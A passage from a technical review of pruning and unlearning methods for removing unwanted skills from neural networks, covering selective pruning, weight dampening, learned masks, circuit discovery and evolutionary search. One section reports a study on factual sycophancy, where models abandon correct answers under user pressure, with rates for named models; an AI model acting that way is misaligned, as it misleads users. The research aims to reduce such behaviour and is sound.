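The units were also large, since they were attention heads and entire MLP layers with 4,096 neurons each. A skill located in five MLP layers can still share neurons in those layers with many other skills.

Copying activations into a working model is also a weaker test than deletion. It shows that five components can account for the difference between two models while the other 403 still do everything the original model could do. A pruned model must work without most of those 403.

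Asiaee then used the ranking to decide where to train, putting small trainable additions into either the blocks with the highest-ranked attention heads or, for comparison, random blocks. For arithmetic, the random blocks gave a slightly lower average loss, 1.278 against 1.310. This wasn't the best possible use of the ranking, which covered attention heads although MLP layers accounted for much of the improvement. Still, the result resembles the one from Michaud and colleagues on Python, where retraining made up for a random choice of components.

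### One meaning, several skills

A neuron with one readable meaning can still serve more than one skill. In an example from Shone and Dunlap, a neuron near the end of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

Someone who wanted a model that knows the Bible and nothing about password cracking would have to keep this component, and so would someone who wanted the opposite, even though the component's meaning is very clear.

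The second-layer neurons in the 21-neuron parity network are similar. ReLU(s − 1) is exactly the number of odd switches beyond the first, and both composite tasks need it. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) treats this kind of reuse as normal, describing natural tasks as hierarchies in which simple functions are inputs to several higher ones. In language models, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) found that related features reuse the same combinations of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a newly trained skill may depend on old neurons from the start.

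Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can interpret them, but each concept presumably helps with other facts too. Removing one fact would then require deleting many neurons, and each deletion would do some damage to other knowledge.

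Closely related skills should share the most components. A neuron that tracks whether a bracket is still open would be useful for Python, JavaScript and algebra. If smaller networks have neurons for broader concepts, as Cammarata found in image models, small language models such as Llama-3.2-1B may be especially hard to narrow to one task.

Superposition and reuse can both make a neuron matter for two skills, but the remedies differ. With superposition, the neuron is the wrong unit to prune, and removing directions or features instead could separate the skills. With reuse, even a perfect list of features would contain a "John" feature that both skills depend on. The best option is then to remove other parts that only the unwanted skill depends on, or to retrain the network until each skill has its own copy of the shared part.

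Pruning depends on which skills get worse when a neuron is removed. Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% instead count what neurons respond to or contribute, so we can't determine how much skills overlap from either figure. Michaud and colleagues measured the effect of removal directly in the parity networks by computing a separate ablation score for every neuron on each of the eight tasks. For Llama, they scored the components only on Python, so their ranking could not distinguish a neuron used only for Python from one used for everything.

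## Scoring components on wanted and unwanted skills together

Greedy pruning for a target task uses no information about the unwanted skill. Suppose two neurons both have an ablation score of 0.01 on Python, but one is essential for answering chemistry questions and the other has no effect on them. If the goal is to remove the chemistry skill, the first neuron should be pruned before the second, but greedy pruning ranks them equally.

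The simplest improvement is to score each component twice, once on a retain set (examples of the abilities to keep) and once on a forget set (examples of the abilities to remove). Pruning then starts with the components that matter for the forget set but not the retain set. Michaud and colleagues had the scores to do this in their parity networks but pruned by the target task's scores alone.

At high sparsity, greedy pruning would remove both neurons in the example anyway. The forget set matters most for neurons near the cutoff, which help the target task a little and the unwanted skill a lot.

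### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave each neuron this score and removed the neurons with the highest scores first:

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In most of their experiments, a neuron's importance was the average absolute value of its output over about 100,000 next-token predictions. This measures how active the neuron is, not how much the loss depends on it, and Yang and colleagues found that activity poorly predicts which neurons a task needs. The ratio probably corrects for some of this, because a neuron that is very active on all text gets a ratio near 1.

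Their procedure, selective pruning, is iterative:

1. Run the model on both sets and record each MLP neuron's average activity.
2. Compute the ratio for every neuron.
3. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios.
4. Measure accuracy on both sets, then start again with the smaller model.

After 50 rounds no MLP neurons are left. Someone who wants a usable model would stop earlier, for example when accuracy on the retain set has dropped by a chosen amount.

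The main test was to remove programming ability and keep general text prediction. In OPT-6.7B, a model that Meta released in 2022, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when general accuracy had fallen by 20%. Coding accuracy therefore fell about seven times as much as general accuracy over the first 5%, but only three times as much over the next 15%. Perplexity doubled on general text when it rose 64-fold on code. That doubling is a large loss, since deleting half the weights of a Llama model of similar size with a standard method raises its perplexity by only about a quarter.

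Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect if similar skills share more neurons. The results also varied by model. This table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text:

| Model | Dropout in training | Pruning MLP neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
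| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

(An attention neuron here is one number in a head's output. Removing whole heads was much less selective.)

Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. Pochinkov and Schoots expected it to spread skills over more neurons and make them harder to separate, but skills were mostly easier to separate in the models trained with it. The evidence is weak, because the four models also differ in their training data and other design choices, and only one was trained without dropout.

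The reverse test, keeping code and removing general text, is more relevant for anyone who wants a narrow model. In that test, average activity was no longer the best measure of importance for MLP neurons, and some ways of pruning attention did worse than random removal. A score that works for removing one skill may therefore work less well for keeping only one.

Pochinkov and Schoots did not run a relearning test, because retraining language models takes a lot of compute. So an 80% loss of coding accuracy could mean that most of the skill is gone, or that it is disrupted and would return after brief training. They also leave open whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text formatted like code.

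*Math Neurosurgery* (2024) describes a related attempt to isolate mathematical ability in five models of up to about eight billion parameters. Its method, MathNeuro, finds the relevant weights using only forward passes. Deleting these weights removed the models' ability to solve mathematical problems, and scaling them strengthened it. The scaling result is useful because deletion alone can't show whether a weight is used to do mathematics or whether removing it merely disrupts the calculation.

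### Ratio or difference

Dividing the two importances is not the only way to combine them. Subtracting one from the other can give the opposite order:

| Neuron | Importance on forget set | Importance on retain set | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.05 |

Ranking by the ratio removes B first, while ranking by the difference removes A first. If damage adds up across neurons, ranking by the ratio removes the most unwanted skill for a given amount of harm to the retained skills. Removing forty neurons like B would reduce the retained skills by 0.4, the same as removing A, but would reduce the unwanted skill by 2.4 instead of 0.8. If there is only one B, though, most of the unwanted skill remains until A is removed too.

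The order under each rule depends on a choice that is easy to miss. The difference weights forgetting and retained ability equally. If retained ability is weighted more than about 1.9 times as heavily as forgetting, B goes first under this rule as well. The ratio depends on ε, and A goes first for any value above about 0.022.

The ratio is also more sensitive to measurement error. If B's true importance on the retain set is 0.03 instead of 0.01, its ratio falls from 6 to 2, the same as A's. A neuron that is almost inactive on both sets can get a huge ratio by chance, even though removing it achieves nothing.

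A ratio also ignores how large the two importances are. A neuron with importances of 100 and 50 has the same ratio as A, although removing it could do enormous damage. This may have happened when Pochinkov and Schoots used their method to make Llama 2 less toxic. One small cut worked well, but perplexity rose above 100,000 after a second cut. They suspect that the second cut included a few MLP neurons with very large outputs, which affect the normalisation step that follows.

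### Shrinking weights instead of deleting them

Pruning treats a weight just over the threshold the same as one far beyond it. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) proposed shrinking weights in proportion to how specialised they are, in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*. They worked on image classifiers and had a different goal, which was to protect privacy by making the network behave as if it had never seen certain training images.

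They measure a weight's importance by taking the slope of the log-probability of the right answer for each example, squaring it, and averaging over the examples. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. If F_forget is a weight's importance on the forget set and F_all its importance on all the training data, the rule is:

- If F_forget is at most α × F_all, leave the weight alone.
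- Otherwise, multiply the weight by λ × F_all / F_forget, or by 1 if that is smaller.

The constants α and λ control how many weights the method changes and by how much. With α = 10 and λ = 1, which Foster and colleagues used for many of their tests, a weight 9 times as important for the forget set does not change. A weight 12 times as important shrinks to 8.3% of its size, and one 50 times as important shrinks to 2%. Every selected weight loses more than 90% of its size, so dampening at these settings is close to deletion. Which weights are selected therefore probably matters more than how much each one shrinks.

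Changing only 1.7% of the weights made a classifier forget rockets, one of 100 classes. In one network, without retraining, accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%.

Comparing the forget set with all the training data saves computation, because the program can compute F_all once and reuse it for every later request. But it works only if the forget set is small. F_all is an average that includes the forget set, so if the forget set is half the data, F_forget can be at most twice F_all, and a threshold of 10 would select nothing. Someone who wants to keep one skill and remove the rest would have to measure importance on the retain set instead. Foster and colleagues note that experiments typically forget no more than 5–10% of the data.

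One of their tests also shows why forgetting examples is different from losing a skill. They trained a network to sort images into 20 broad categories and then made it forget pictures of the sea. For comparison, they trained a new network without any sea pictures, and it still put 91.5% of sea pictures in the right category, apparently because it had learned from similar scenes. This is the ideal outcome for privacy, but it is a problem for someone who wants the skill gone, because even a network that never saw the forget set can have it.

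### How much the forget set adds

A direct comparison of scores comes from Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, a method that makes image models smaller and removes the influence of chosen training data at the same time. It uses the two sets in three stages:

1. A penalty during training pushes weights towards zero, and pushes harder on groups of weights with large gradients on the forget set relative to the retain set.
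2. Pruning divides each group's usual importance by that same ratio, so groups tied to the forget set are more likely to go.
3. Further training raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

In one experiment, they removed half the channels in each layer of a small image classifier and made it forget a random half of its training images. The ideal result was a network retrained without those images and then pruned. The table shows how far each version's accuracy was from this ideal, on average:

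| Score | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ratio of forget to retain | 0.06 |
| Forget set only | 0.07 |
| Retain set only | 0.71 |
| Same score for every group | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 1.09 |

The version that used only the retain set is the closest to ordinary greedy pruning for a target task, and it did no better than giving every group the same score. Adding the forget set accounted for almost all of the improvement. Dividing by the retain importance hardly helped, probably because every version also trained on the retain set.

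However, this experiment differs from removing a skill. A random half of the images contains the same kinds of objects as the other half, so the network only had to lose traces of particular pictures. Even a network pruned with no attempt at forgetting was 0.78 points from the ideal. The first stage of training reduced that gap to 0.41, the new pruning score then reduced it to 0.34, and the final training reduced it to 0.06. Choosing different components to prune therefore helped less than either kind of training.

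In another test, the network had to forget an entire class. Pruning without an unlearning step already gave a 100% error rate on that class, presumably because the retraining data contained no examples of it. Zero accuracy on a forget set can therefore be easy to achieve, and is weak evidence that the network has lost the ability.

The second set can also contain skills to keep. Tian and colleagues propose a method that scores weights on both general text and examples of the target tasks. It sorts a layer's inputs by whether they are more active on general text, more active on the tasks, or about equally active on both. Weights on inputs in the first two groups get the score from the matching data. Weights on shared inputs get the sum of both scores, which makes them more likely to be kept.

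With half the weights of Qwen3-32B removed, the method averaged 68.4% on three question-answering tests, compared with 67.3% for Wanda and 72.5% for the full model. With 75% removed, it averaged 35.4% and Wanda 34.0%, and with 90% removed, both were near chance. These gains are small, especially since the task examples came from the training portions of the same three tests. The method also protects the weights that mainly serve general text, and someone making a narrow model would want to remove those weights first.

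### Components that both sets use

Scoring components on two sets shows which ones matter for both, but not what to do with them. In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) make language models forget made-up personal details and other texts. They find the units that matter most for the forget set, then retrain those units and the attention layers instead of deleting anything. The units are the numbers that each MLP layer adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside the layer.

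On one benchmark, the method selected 1,870 of 131,072 units in a Llama model with seven billion parameters, but 23,089 of 32,768 in OLMo-1B, even though the threshold was stricter for OLMo. The memorised texts therefore seem to be much less concentrated in the smaller model, which would make them harder to remove by pruning.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared two versions for OLMo, one that skipped units that also mattered for the retain set and one that retrained those units too. Retraining the shared units preserved the retained knowledge slightly better. This doesn't mean that deleting them would be safe, because retraining can change what a unit does for one set and preserve what it does for the other, while deletion removes both.

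Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Forget-It-All*, where they removed several concepts at once from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. To find the weights for golf balls, they compared each weight's average contribution with the prompt "a golf ball on the table" and with "a table". The score is the difference between the two averages minus the usual variation for the plain prompt, with negative values set to zero.

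Deleting every weight used by any unwanted concept would badly damage the images. The method therefore keeps weights that respond to most of the concepts, on the assumption that they do something generally useful. It deleted under 0.3% of the weights to remove ten kinds of object. A classifier recognised the intended object in 90.3% of images from the original model and in 1.9% after the deletion.

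The damage to the wanted skills is clearer in a test that removed five of the ten objects. Recognition of the removed objects fell to 2.1%, but recognition of the other five also fell, from about 94% in the original model to 76.7%. The eight other methods in the comparison all achieved a worse balance. Deng and colleagues report that image quality declines further when hundreds of concepts are removed, because the method has to delete more weights. A narrow model would have to lose far more concepts than that.

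Keeping weights that respond to most of the unwanted concepts makes sense when the concepts have little in common, such as golf balls and churches. If the list were ten kinds of firearm, a weight that responded to all ten might represent guns in general, and the method would keep it.

### Removing sycophancy with 1,000 weights

The most careful recent test of two-set scoring is in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), which studies factual sycophancy, an unwanted behaviour in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. The forget set for each model consisted of 512 examples of this behaviour, and the retain set consisted of ordinary factual questions and instructions.

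The third way they combined the scores was to protect the small fraction of weights in each matrix that mattered most for the retain set. They then ranked the rest by their scores on the forget set alone and set the top 1,000 to zero. If neurons A and B from the earlier example were weights, a retain-set cutoff of 0.3 would protect A and remove B, while a cutoff of 0.5 would remove A first.

Both scores use the first-order estimate, but they treat signs differently. For the retain set, Shapira and colleagues averaged the absolute value, as Molchanov and colleagues did. For the forget set, they kept the sign because they wanted to select only weights whose removal would make sycophantic answers less likely.

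Removing a thousand weights from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, about one ten-millionth of the candidates, made either model substantially less sycophantic, including on new questions and under forms of pressure that were not in the forget set. Performance on reading, factual knowledge and coding stayed close to the original.

A control that removed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices also left general performance largely unchanged. Good general scores after such a small cut therefore aren't evidence that the weights were well chosen. The stronger evidence is that sycophancy fell in situations the forget set didn't cover.

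But the pruned models also corrected themselves less often when their first answer was wrong and an expert, a reference work or a tool pointed to the right one. They could still learn a new labelling scheme from a few examples in the prompt about as well as before, so the damage was fairly specific to revising answers in response to claims.

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection with a forget set that contained only claims from reliable sources and no opinions from users. About a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as before. The overlap was 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, and far less than a third when they selected weights for recalling facts. The two behaviours therefore share a substantial part of their weights, but far from all.

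Differences between unpruned models are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the same suggestion, they adopted it 27% and 98% of the time, respectively.

The retain set contained no examples of useful correction, so the method did not specifically protect the weights involved. Adding such examples is an obvious next step and might work, since about two thirds of the selected weights were not shared. It is unknown whether the unshared weights would be enough to reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues think separating the two behaviours will probably require targeted training.

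### What a second score cannot fix

If both skills need a component, no way of combining its two scores makes it safe to delete. In the 21-neuron parity network, for example, no neuron scores high on {0} and low on {0,1,2}, so dividing the scores, subtracting them or setting a cutoff can't remove the first task and keep the second. With both scores, however, you can at least detect the problem before pruning, which you can't do with a target-only score.

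Low scores are not a guarantee either, because this method still scores components one at a time and so misses backups and cancelling pairs, as ordinary greedy pruning does. Rescoring after each round can help with backups, but Pochinkov and Schoots found it made little difference in the early rounds.

The other limit, as Pochinkov and Schoots point out, is that their method can remove only an ability that a dataset captures neatly, and often no such dataset exists. Programming is an easy case because there is so much code to sample. Manipulation, which they mention as a skill worth removing, is harder to represent because it depends on the situation and can look like ordinary persuasion.

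The examples in a forget set also determine how far the removal extends. The sycophancy examples covered new phrasings and new kinds of pressure, but Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same weights caused excessive praise of a user's work, which people also call sycophancy.

The problem is worse for a narrow model, because its unwanted skills are everything except the target task. A large sample of general text is a reasonable forget set for common skills, but a rare and dangerous skill, such as knowing how to modify a particular pathogen, might appear in only a few documents out of millions. Those documents would barely change an average over the whole sample. To give the skill any weight in the scores, the developer has to know about it in advance and collect examples of it separately.

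## Choosing the whole set of components at once

Scoring components on two sets still judges each component separately. The alternative is to judge complete masks, which are lists of ones and zeros recording which components stay and which go. For a mask m, the problem is to minimise

L_target(m) + λ × (number of components kept) − μ × L_unwanted(m)

L_target and L_unwanted are the pruned network's losses on the target task and on the unwanted skill. The constant λ is the penalty for each component kept, and μ sets the weight on forgetting.

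Greedy pruning solves a simpler version of this problem. It sets μ to zero and assumes that removing several components changes the loss by the sum of their separate effects. The best mask then keeps every component whose removal would add more than λ to the loss. When the assumption fails, no general shortcut is guaranteed to find the best mask.

Trying every mask is impossible. Each of Llama-3.2-1B's 131,072 MLP neurons (8,192 in each of 16 layers) can be kept or removed, so there are 2^131,072 masks, a number with 39,457 digits. Requiring exactly half the neurons to be kept shortens that number by only three digits. Practical methods therefore search for a good mask, not necessarily the best one. Some adjust the mask using gradients, and others make small random changes and keep the ones that help.

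### How learned masks work

The gradient approach usually has five steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that only the mask can change.
2. Give each component an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to stay.
3. Draw a random mask using these numbers, run the network with it on a batch of examples, and compute the objective.
4. Adjust the numbers in the direction that lowers the objective, then repeat with a new mask and a new batch.
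5. At the end, keep the components whose numbers are above a threshold and delete the rest.

It would be simpler to multiply each component's output by a value between 0 and 1 and train those values directly, but a fractional mask can work well and have no equivalent in ones and zeros. In the earlier example of cancellation, contributions of 3, −3 and 1 add up to a target of 1, and the best mask of ones and zeros keeps only the 1. Training the values directly, with a small penalty on their sum, keeps about a third of the 3 and nothing else. The output is still about 1, and the penalty is about a third as large. Rounding that mask to ones and zeros then removes every component.

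Random masks prevent this. If the 3 is present a third of the time, the output is either 3 or 0, and the average loss is 1 instead of 0.

An ordinary coin toss has no useful gradient, so many methods use a smoothed version called the hard concrete distribution. It draws a value between −0.1 and 1.1, then replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. At the usual settings, a component whose adjustable number is 0 gets exactly 0 or 1 about a third of the time and something in between otherwise. If the number rises to 3, the component gets exactly 1 about 80% of the time. Training therefore starts with mostly in-between values and moves towards values of exactly 0 or 1.

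Another option is to round every mask value to 0 or 1 when running the network, but compute the gradient as if there had been no rounding. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) used this method to find the weights a network needs for one subtask. It also describes inverting the mask as a useful check. If the selected weights serve only that subtask, the remaining weights should fail at it but still do the others.

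### Why masks can find sets that a ranking misses

Masking components at random lets us measure each component's effect with many combinations of the others present. In the earlier example of two neurons that back each other up, one-shot pruning deletes both and keeps a third neuron that matters less. If each of the three neurons is present half the time, removing one of the backups raises the average loss by 0.30, while removing the third neuron raises it by only 0.07, so both backups now correctly rank above the third neuron.

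Cancellation is harder, and the result depends on where training starts. If λ is 0.1 and each of the three contributions starts with a 50% chance of staying, following the gradient of the average objective with respect to those chances lowers them to zero for the 3 and the −3 and raises the chance for the 1 to 100%, which gives the best mask. But if all three start out certain to stay, training removes none of them, because removing any one alone adds at least 0.5 to the loss and reduces the penalty by only 0.1. Training is then stuck at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves.

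The reward for forgetting can cause a different failure, because a loss has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of a correct answer on the unwanted skill from one in a million to one in a trillion adds 13.8 to the loss on that skill, although the skill was already gone. Halving the probability of every correct Python token adds only 0.7 to the loss on the target task. With equal weights, a mask could therefore score better by damaging the target task to make the unwanted answers even less likely. A safer reward stops growing once the network is only guessing on the unwanted skill.

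Masks can also overfit, since training adjusts one number per component and can therefore fit quirks in a small set of examples. Because the weights stay frozen, a learned mask, like an ablation score, doesn't reflect what retraining could repair.

### Evidence from finding circuits

Most tests of learned masks come from interpretability research, where the aim is to find the smallest circuit for a task. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (NeurIPS 2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues learned masks over the connections between components. They gradually raised the required sparsity during training and adjusted the penalty to reach it.

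They compared Edge Pruning with ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, and with ranking connections by gradient estimates. The task was to name the recipient in a sentence, using GPT-2 Small with about 96.6% of its connections removed. The table gives each circuit's divergence from the full model's predictions, where lower is better:

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
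|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (ACDC) | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| Gradient estimates | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The gradient estimates did no better with 500 times as many examples, so a shortage of data did not limit them. On two simpler tasks, including one with a single sentence template, the three methods were much closer at low sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that judging connections separately works well enough when the task is that simple. These results are some of the best evidence that choosing a set jointly beats ranking, and they suggest that the advantage should grow as tasks get harder and more connections are removed.

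Edge Pruning also found the exact circuit in two small transformers that the researchers had compiled from known programs. In CodeLlama-13B, it found a circuit that evaluates logical expressions using 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million connections. The circuit was 79.3% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. Finding the circuit took 32 Nvidia H100 chips.

However, a circuit of 1,041 connections still depends on running the full model. When Edge Pruning cuts a connection, it replaces the signal with the one the full model produces on an altered prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. A standalone narrow model would have to work without these replacement signals.

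*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reduced the running time by using gradient estimates for a lenient first cut and Edge Pruning for the rest. On the recipient task, this took 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921 and gave almost the same divergence (0.188 against 0.190). The hybrid kept a group of attention heads that stop the model from choosing the wrong name. Those heads score low individually, and gradient estimates alone missed some of them at the same final sparsity. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and GPT-2 Small, and did not tune the first cut, which could delete something important if it were too strict.

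Michaud and colleagues removed neurons rather than connections, so *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) is the closest test to theirs. It trained masks on whole layers, attention heads and single neurons at the same time. If a layer's mask ends at zero, everything inside that layer is removed too.

Their method removed 91% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small for the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and the remaining circuit was right on 98.4% of test examples. For naming the recipient, it removed 74% and was right on 95.8%. It took about six minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 gigabytes for Edge Pruning. It also worked on Llama-3.2-1B, where it removed 81% of the MLP neurons for the pronoun task.

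The predictions were less faithful than Edge Pruning's, with a divergence of 0.47 against 0.17 on the recipient task. A pruned model can give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one and still differ considerably from the full model in the probabilities it gives other words. The training also fitted 55,465 mask values to at most 200 examples, with 500 passes through them, which is a lot for such small tasks. The test examples were new but came from the same datasets, so the masks may still be overfitted to that style of sentence.

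Haider and colleagues did not compare their masks with a ranking of the same neurons. The other methods they tested choose connections or single weights, so it is unsurprising that those methods leave most neurons in place. The test shows that learned masks can remove most neurons for a narrow task, but not that greedy pruning would have done worse.

They also decided against setting removed components to zero, arguing that the mask could then produce a new solution from the surviving parts instead of finding the one the model normally uses. A new solution would mislead someone studying the model, but it might suit someone who just wants a small Python model, provided it also worked on code outside the training examples.

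### Searching without gradients

Evolutionary search needs only a way to score each candidate. In *EvoPress*, Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024) used it to decide which layers of a language model to remove or how heavily to prune each one. They first found that the damage from separate removals doesn't always add up. Removing one set of layers from Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity from 5.54 to 188, but removing those layers and some others raised it to only 24.

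EvoPress starts with one pruned model of the required size and repeats three steps:

1. Make several copies, each with a small random swap, such as restoring one layer and removing another.
2. Score all the copies on a little text, then score the best few on more text.
3. Replace the current model with the best copy if that copy scores higher.

A single swap corrects greedy pruning in both earlier examples. In the example with cancelling contributions, iterative pruning keeps the contribution of 3, and swapping it for the contribution of 1 lowers the loss from 2 to 0. In the example with backups, swapping the third neuron for either backup lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.02. The search can still get stuck when an improvement requires several swaps at once, although EvoPress sometimes makes two or three together.

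To check the search against the true optimum, Sieberling and colleagues removed six of the 16 pairs of neighbouring blocks in Llama-3-8B. There are 8,008 ways to do this, few enough to try them all. EvoPress found the best one in its sixth generation, after evaluating 56 models.

They also used it to set the sparsity of each layer, while SparseGPT chose which weights to remove. At 70% sparsity overall, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 28.8, compared with 85.8 when every layer had the same sparsity and 48.1 with the best earlier method for setting sparsity by layer. The pruned model was still far worse than the original.

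Searching over neurons would be much slower. Sieberling and colleagues prove that if the damage from each removal adds up, the expected number of generations grows at most in proportion to k(n − k)/c, where n is the number of units, k the number removed and c the number of copies per generation. This expression is 7.5 for the pairs of blocks and about 67 million for removing half of Llama-3.2-1B's 131,072 neurons with 64 copies per generation. The proof leaves out a constant factor, so these values don't predict the number of generations, but the gap between them shows why the method suits dozens or hundreds of large units better than so many small ones.

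Extracting a narrow model would also require a different score. EvoPress selects candidates whose predictions on general text stay close to the original model's, which tends to preserve unwanted skills along with wanted ones. The objective at the start of this section could easily replace that score, since the search needs no gradient.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated pruning might separate skills better, and they cite *Pruning-as-Search* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *Pruning-as-Search* learns a mask for image networks. It attaches a value to each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image), rounds that value to 0 or 1, and trains the values with a penalty for exceeding a computing budget.

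Unlike the circuit methods, this method trains the network's weights along with the mask, so the choice of channels can depend on how well the remaining ones adapt. This addresses the problem with frozen weights. A channel that the mask switches off keeps its old weights, so it can return unchanged if needed. Methods that shrink unpromising channels towards zero make it much harder to bring them back.

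Li and colleagues halved the computation of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 77.1% to 76.7%. Cutting all layers equally gave 74.5%. They also pruned networks that outline objects and that turn pictures of horses into zebras. They were studying compression and did not test whether the smaller networks lost a skill. The citation is evidence that better pruning methods exist, but not evidence that they would separate skills.

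None of the other work so far in this section included an unwanted skill in the objective either. Bhaskar, Gu, Haider and their colleagues looked for circuits, and Sieberling and colleagues compressed models.

### Removing chosen facts and keeping the rest

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, did include one. They tried to make GPT-2 models lose small sets of facts, such as "a house is a building", without losing other facts or general fluency. Each set had between 11 and 40 facts. They froze the weights and trained a mask on the upper half of the layers, with four terms in the loss:

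- On the chosen facts, the pruned model should give every word in its vocabulary the same probability.
- On other facts, its predictions should match the original model's.
- On ordinary text, its predictions should also match the original's.
- The mask should remove as few weights as possible.

The first term prevents unlimited reward because it is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly. Pushing the correct word's probability below that even level increases the term.

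This table shows the average change in perplexity for GPT-2 Small on seven sets of facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The percentages removed refer to the upper half of the model:

| Removed | Chosen facts (162 before) | Other facts (73 before) | Ordinary text (38 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% of weights, learned mask | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 1.4% of weights, at random | +24 | +15 | +2.2 |
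| 4.7% of neurons, learned mask | +716 | +22 | +4.1 |
| 4.7% of neurons, at random | +24 | +8 | +8.3 |

The weight masks separated the chosen facts from the rest almost perfectly. They also worked on 20 other ways of phrasing the facts, and on larger GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The neuron masks suppressed the chosen facts but damaged other facts more than random removal did, even though the training penalised that damage. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the neurons for the chosen facts also represent other knowledge. This suggests that a better choice of neurons may not solve the problem.

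They also trained weight masks without some of the objective's terms. When they left out the term for other facts, perplexity on those facts rose by about 1,700, although ordinary text was barely affected. The mask had apparently suppressed the model's ability to complete any fact in that format. Maintaining performance on general text did not preserve this specific ability when the objective didn't include it.

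The weight masks did suppress these facts, but GPT-2 Small already predicted them poorly. Its original perplexity of 162 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.6% for the correct word, which the masks lowered to about 0.13%. The correct word's average rank among the model's predictions fell from about 45th to 366th.

The masks were also far from unique. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the weights selected for the same facts overlapped by only 3–4%. On three of the sets, removing one mask's weights raised perplexity on the chosen facts by 379 on average, while removing the weights from three masks together raised it by 1,984. Removing one mask therefore left other weights in place that helped the model produce the facts. Removing all three also raised perplexity on other facts by 45, more than removing one did.

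A further experiment tested whether the knowledge would come back with training. Bayazit and colleagues removed facts relevant to 363 questions from a commonsense test, then fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the test's training questions in three ways. These are the changes in accuracy on the 363 questions, in percentage points, compared with fine-tuning the unpruned model:

| What fine-tuning could change | Weight mask | Neuron mask | Random weights |
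|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | −14.4 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| Small additions to the weights (LoRA) | −4.0 | +1.3 | −1.8 |
| All weights | −3.6 | +1.5 | +2.4 |

After removal by neuron mask, the loss disappeared once fine-tuning could change more than the output layer. With weight masks, some of the loss remained, but with LoRA the gap from random removal was only about two points. The unpruned model scored 37–49% on these five-choice questions, so it had little knowledge to lose.

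*Circuit Breaking* (2023) is a second test of removing one behaviour and keeping the rest. Its mask cuts 84 connections in GPT-2 and replaces their signals with average values. This made the model write much less toxic text without harming its other behaviour.

Both studies remove something small from a model and keep nearly everything else. Making a narrow Python model would mean keeping a small set of abilities and removing the many others. The objective would only need different examples in each term, but the search would be harder because the mask has to remove far more and the unwanted examples must cover far more skills. Weight masks would also leave the model's matrices the same size. Neuron masks could shrink the model, but they failed to keep other facts intact.

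## Training the network so that skills separate before pruning

If two skills use the same neurons, no search over masks will separate them cleanly. The alternative is to change the weights first, so that the skills use different neurons before pruning starts. This can be done by training an existing network further or by training a new one from scratch. So far, the evidence that this approach removes unwanted skills from language models comes from models trained from scratch.

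### A penalty that empties whole neurons

Michaud and colleagues trained their networks further on the target task alone, with a penalty called the group lasso added to the loss:

total = loss on the target task + λ × (sum of the norms of all components)

A component's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum of norms. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength.

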